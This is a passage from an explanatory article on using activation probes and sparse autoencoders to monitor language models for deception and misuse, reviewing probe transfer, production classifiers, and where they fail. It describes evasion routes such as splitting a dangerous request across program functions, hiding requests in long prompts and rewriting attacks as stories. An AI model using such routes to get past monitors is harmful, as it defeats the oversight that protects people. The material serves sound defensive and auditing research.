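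AUC averages over all pairs of deceptive and neutral examples, while a strict threshold depends on the few neutral examples that look most deceptive. The minimum-distance view rightly focuses on these closest cases. But knowing the margin between complete states would not have let an auditor predict the 18.9%. The probe uses only one direction, so the auditor needs the gap along that direction.

In this test, the researchers replayed Gemini's records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The probe detected how GLM-4.7-Flash represents Gemini's deceptive behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a probe can detect a model's own intention to deceive.

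New kinds of prompts cause larger failures. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests and measured over 98% accuracy on test prompts from the same source as the training data. On prompts from other sources, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, in some cases to almost zero. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned superficial patterns. An auditor could not have predicted it from a margin on the original prompts, because harmful and harmless states were clearly distinguishable there.

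Some probes do transfer. *Rift* (2026) describes each state by its similarity to the states of 48 shared reference texts, which makes models with different dimensions comparable. A deception probe trained on Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and it also transferred between languages and ways of prompting the lie. The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, but the transfer between languages remained after the researchers padded the honest prompts to equal length. The researchers elicited these lies on purpose, but the result is evidence that some deception probes learn more than the quirks of their training set.

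### Probes in deployed systems

Developers now use probes because they add little computation, since the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

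This is strong practical evidence, but it differs in kind from a minimum-distance guarantee because it covers only what these attackers tried in that time. Earlier attackers had evaded a previous system by splitting a request across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to reassemble it. No list of dangerous requests in ordinary wording would have included that prompt.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind. Their findings influenced the probes that Google deployed. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long ones had up to about a million, with the request next to or among whole code repositories.

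| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

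An auditor could have predicted the averaged probe's failure by measuring the margin between averaged states, which shrinks as prompts grow, however well the individual tokens' states are separated. Suppose every token's state has length at most R, and replacing a 100-token request with harmless text leaves the other tokens' states unchanged. The replacement can move the average state by up to R in a 200-token prompt, but by at most R/4,500 in a 900,000-token prompt.

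The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected avoids this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average. But using the maximum gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe also missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 20.65%. An auditor could not have predicted these misses from a margin for the original wording.

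*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that carries a memory from token to token and was trained on over a million labelled passages from the work of AI agents. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless validation records, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7%. The probe's extensive training may explain part of its advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading activations.

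In a replay of attacks on the monitored model, counting every flagged attack as blocked reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but replayed attacks can't adapt to the probe. An auditor could apply Tramèr's test to any claim that such a probe withstands all rewordings up to a certain size.

### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

A sparse autoencoder could in theory make information more usable by separating features that overlap in the state. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by adding probes that read its features to a toolkit of five ordinary methods. For each of the 113 properties, they chose the method that did best on validation data. This was the sparse autoencoder for 14 properties, and adding it made the average test result slightly worse. The autoencoder also gave no overall advantage with few examples, unequal classes or wrong labels. On eight sets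 of altered prompts, such as translations, its probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an autoencoder can get the strengths of features wrong. In one example, a two-dimensional layer stores three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third have opposite directions and partly cancel, so the state is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which shrinks the second feature to a fifth of its true strength and misses the third.

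In the coding view, this error occurs because features with strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same state. The margin between the two combinations is therefore zero, and no decoder could tell them apart. If one of the opposite features meant danger, the auditor would need a different layer or additional information.

Their other example has the same geometry as the three colours, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The autoencoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. Here too, the state alone does not determine the original strengths, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same state. But a decoder that searched for combinations of at most two features would find 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and so detect the second feature. The autoencoder misses the second feature because it computes its answer in a single step. Cui and colleagues prove that such an autoencoder recovers all features correctly when features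 are so rare that two hardly ever occur together.

Good scores on standard evaluations don't rule out these problems. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. An auditor should therefore compare an autoencoder with a nearly random one, as well as with a simple probe.

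### Where a margin is useful

The half-distance rule is most useful for showing that something is impossible. Suppose two prompts that need different treatment have states 0.5 apart, and disturbances of up to 0.3 can occur in any direction. Moving each state 0.25 toward the other makes them identical. No monitor that reads only this layer can then guarantee the right response to both prompts, whether it is a linear probe, a large neural network or a person. A positive guarantee is weaker than this result because it doesn't specify a practical decoder. The auditor can respond by reading another layer, more tokens or the text itself.

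An auditor can also use the margin to choose numerical precision. With a margin of 0.8 in 4,096 dimensions, the rounding step must be below 0.0125 so that rounding moves each state by less than 0.4, half the margin. If other disturbances may already move a state by 0.3, only 0.1 remains for rounding, and the limit on the step falls to about 0.003. The choice of layer can affect this limit even more. In a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B, Nikolaou and colleagues measured minimum distances of 0.005 in the first layer, 0.465 in the middle and 3.975 at the end. For the sampled prompts, an auditor could therefore use rounding steps about 800 times as large in the final layer as in the first.

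The third use is to retest a fixed list of safety-critical prompt pairs after every change to a model, as software engineers rerun old tests after changing a program. The auditor should compare the distance within each pair with the typical length of a state and with the effect of harmless rewording. If a pair has moved closer together by these measures, the auditor knows which two prompts to investigate. Running the same probe on both versions of the model would also show whether the difference is still readable. Some pairs should remain secret, because a developer who knows the whole list could train the model to separate only those prompts.
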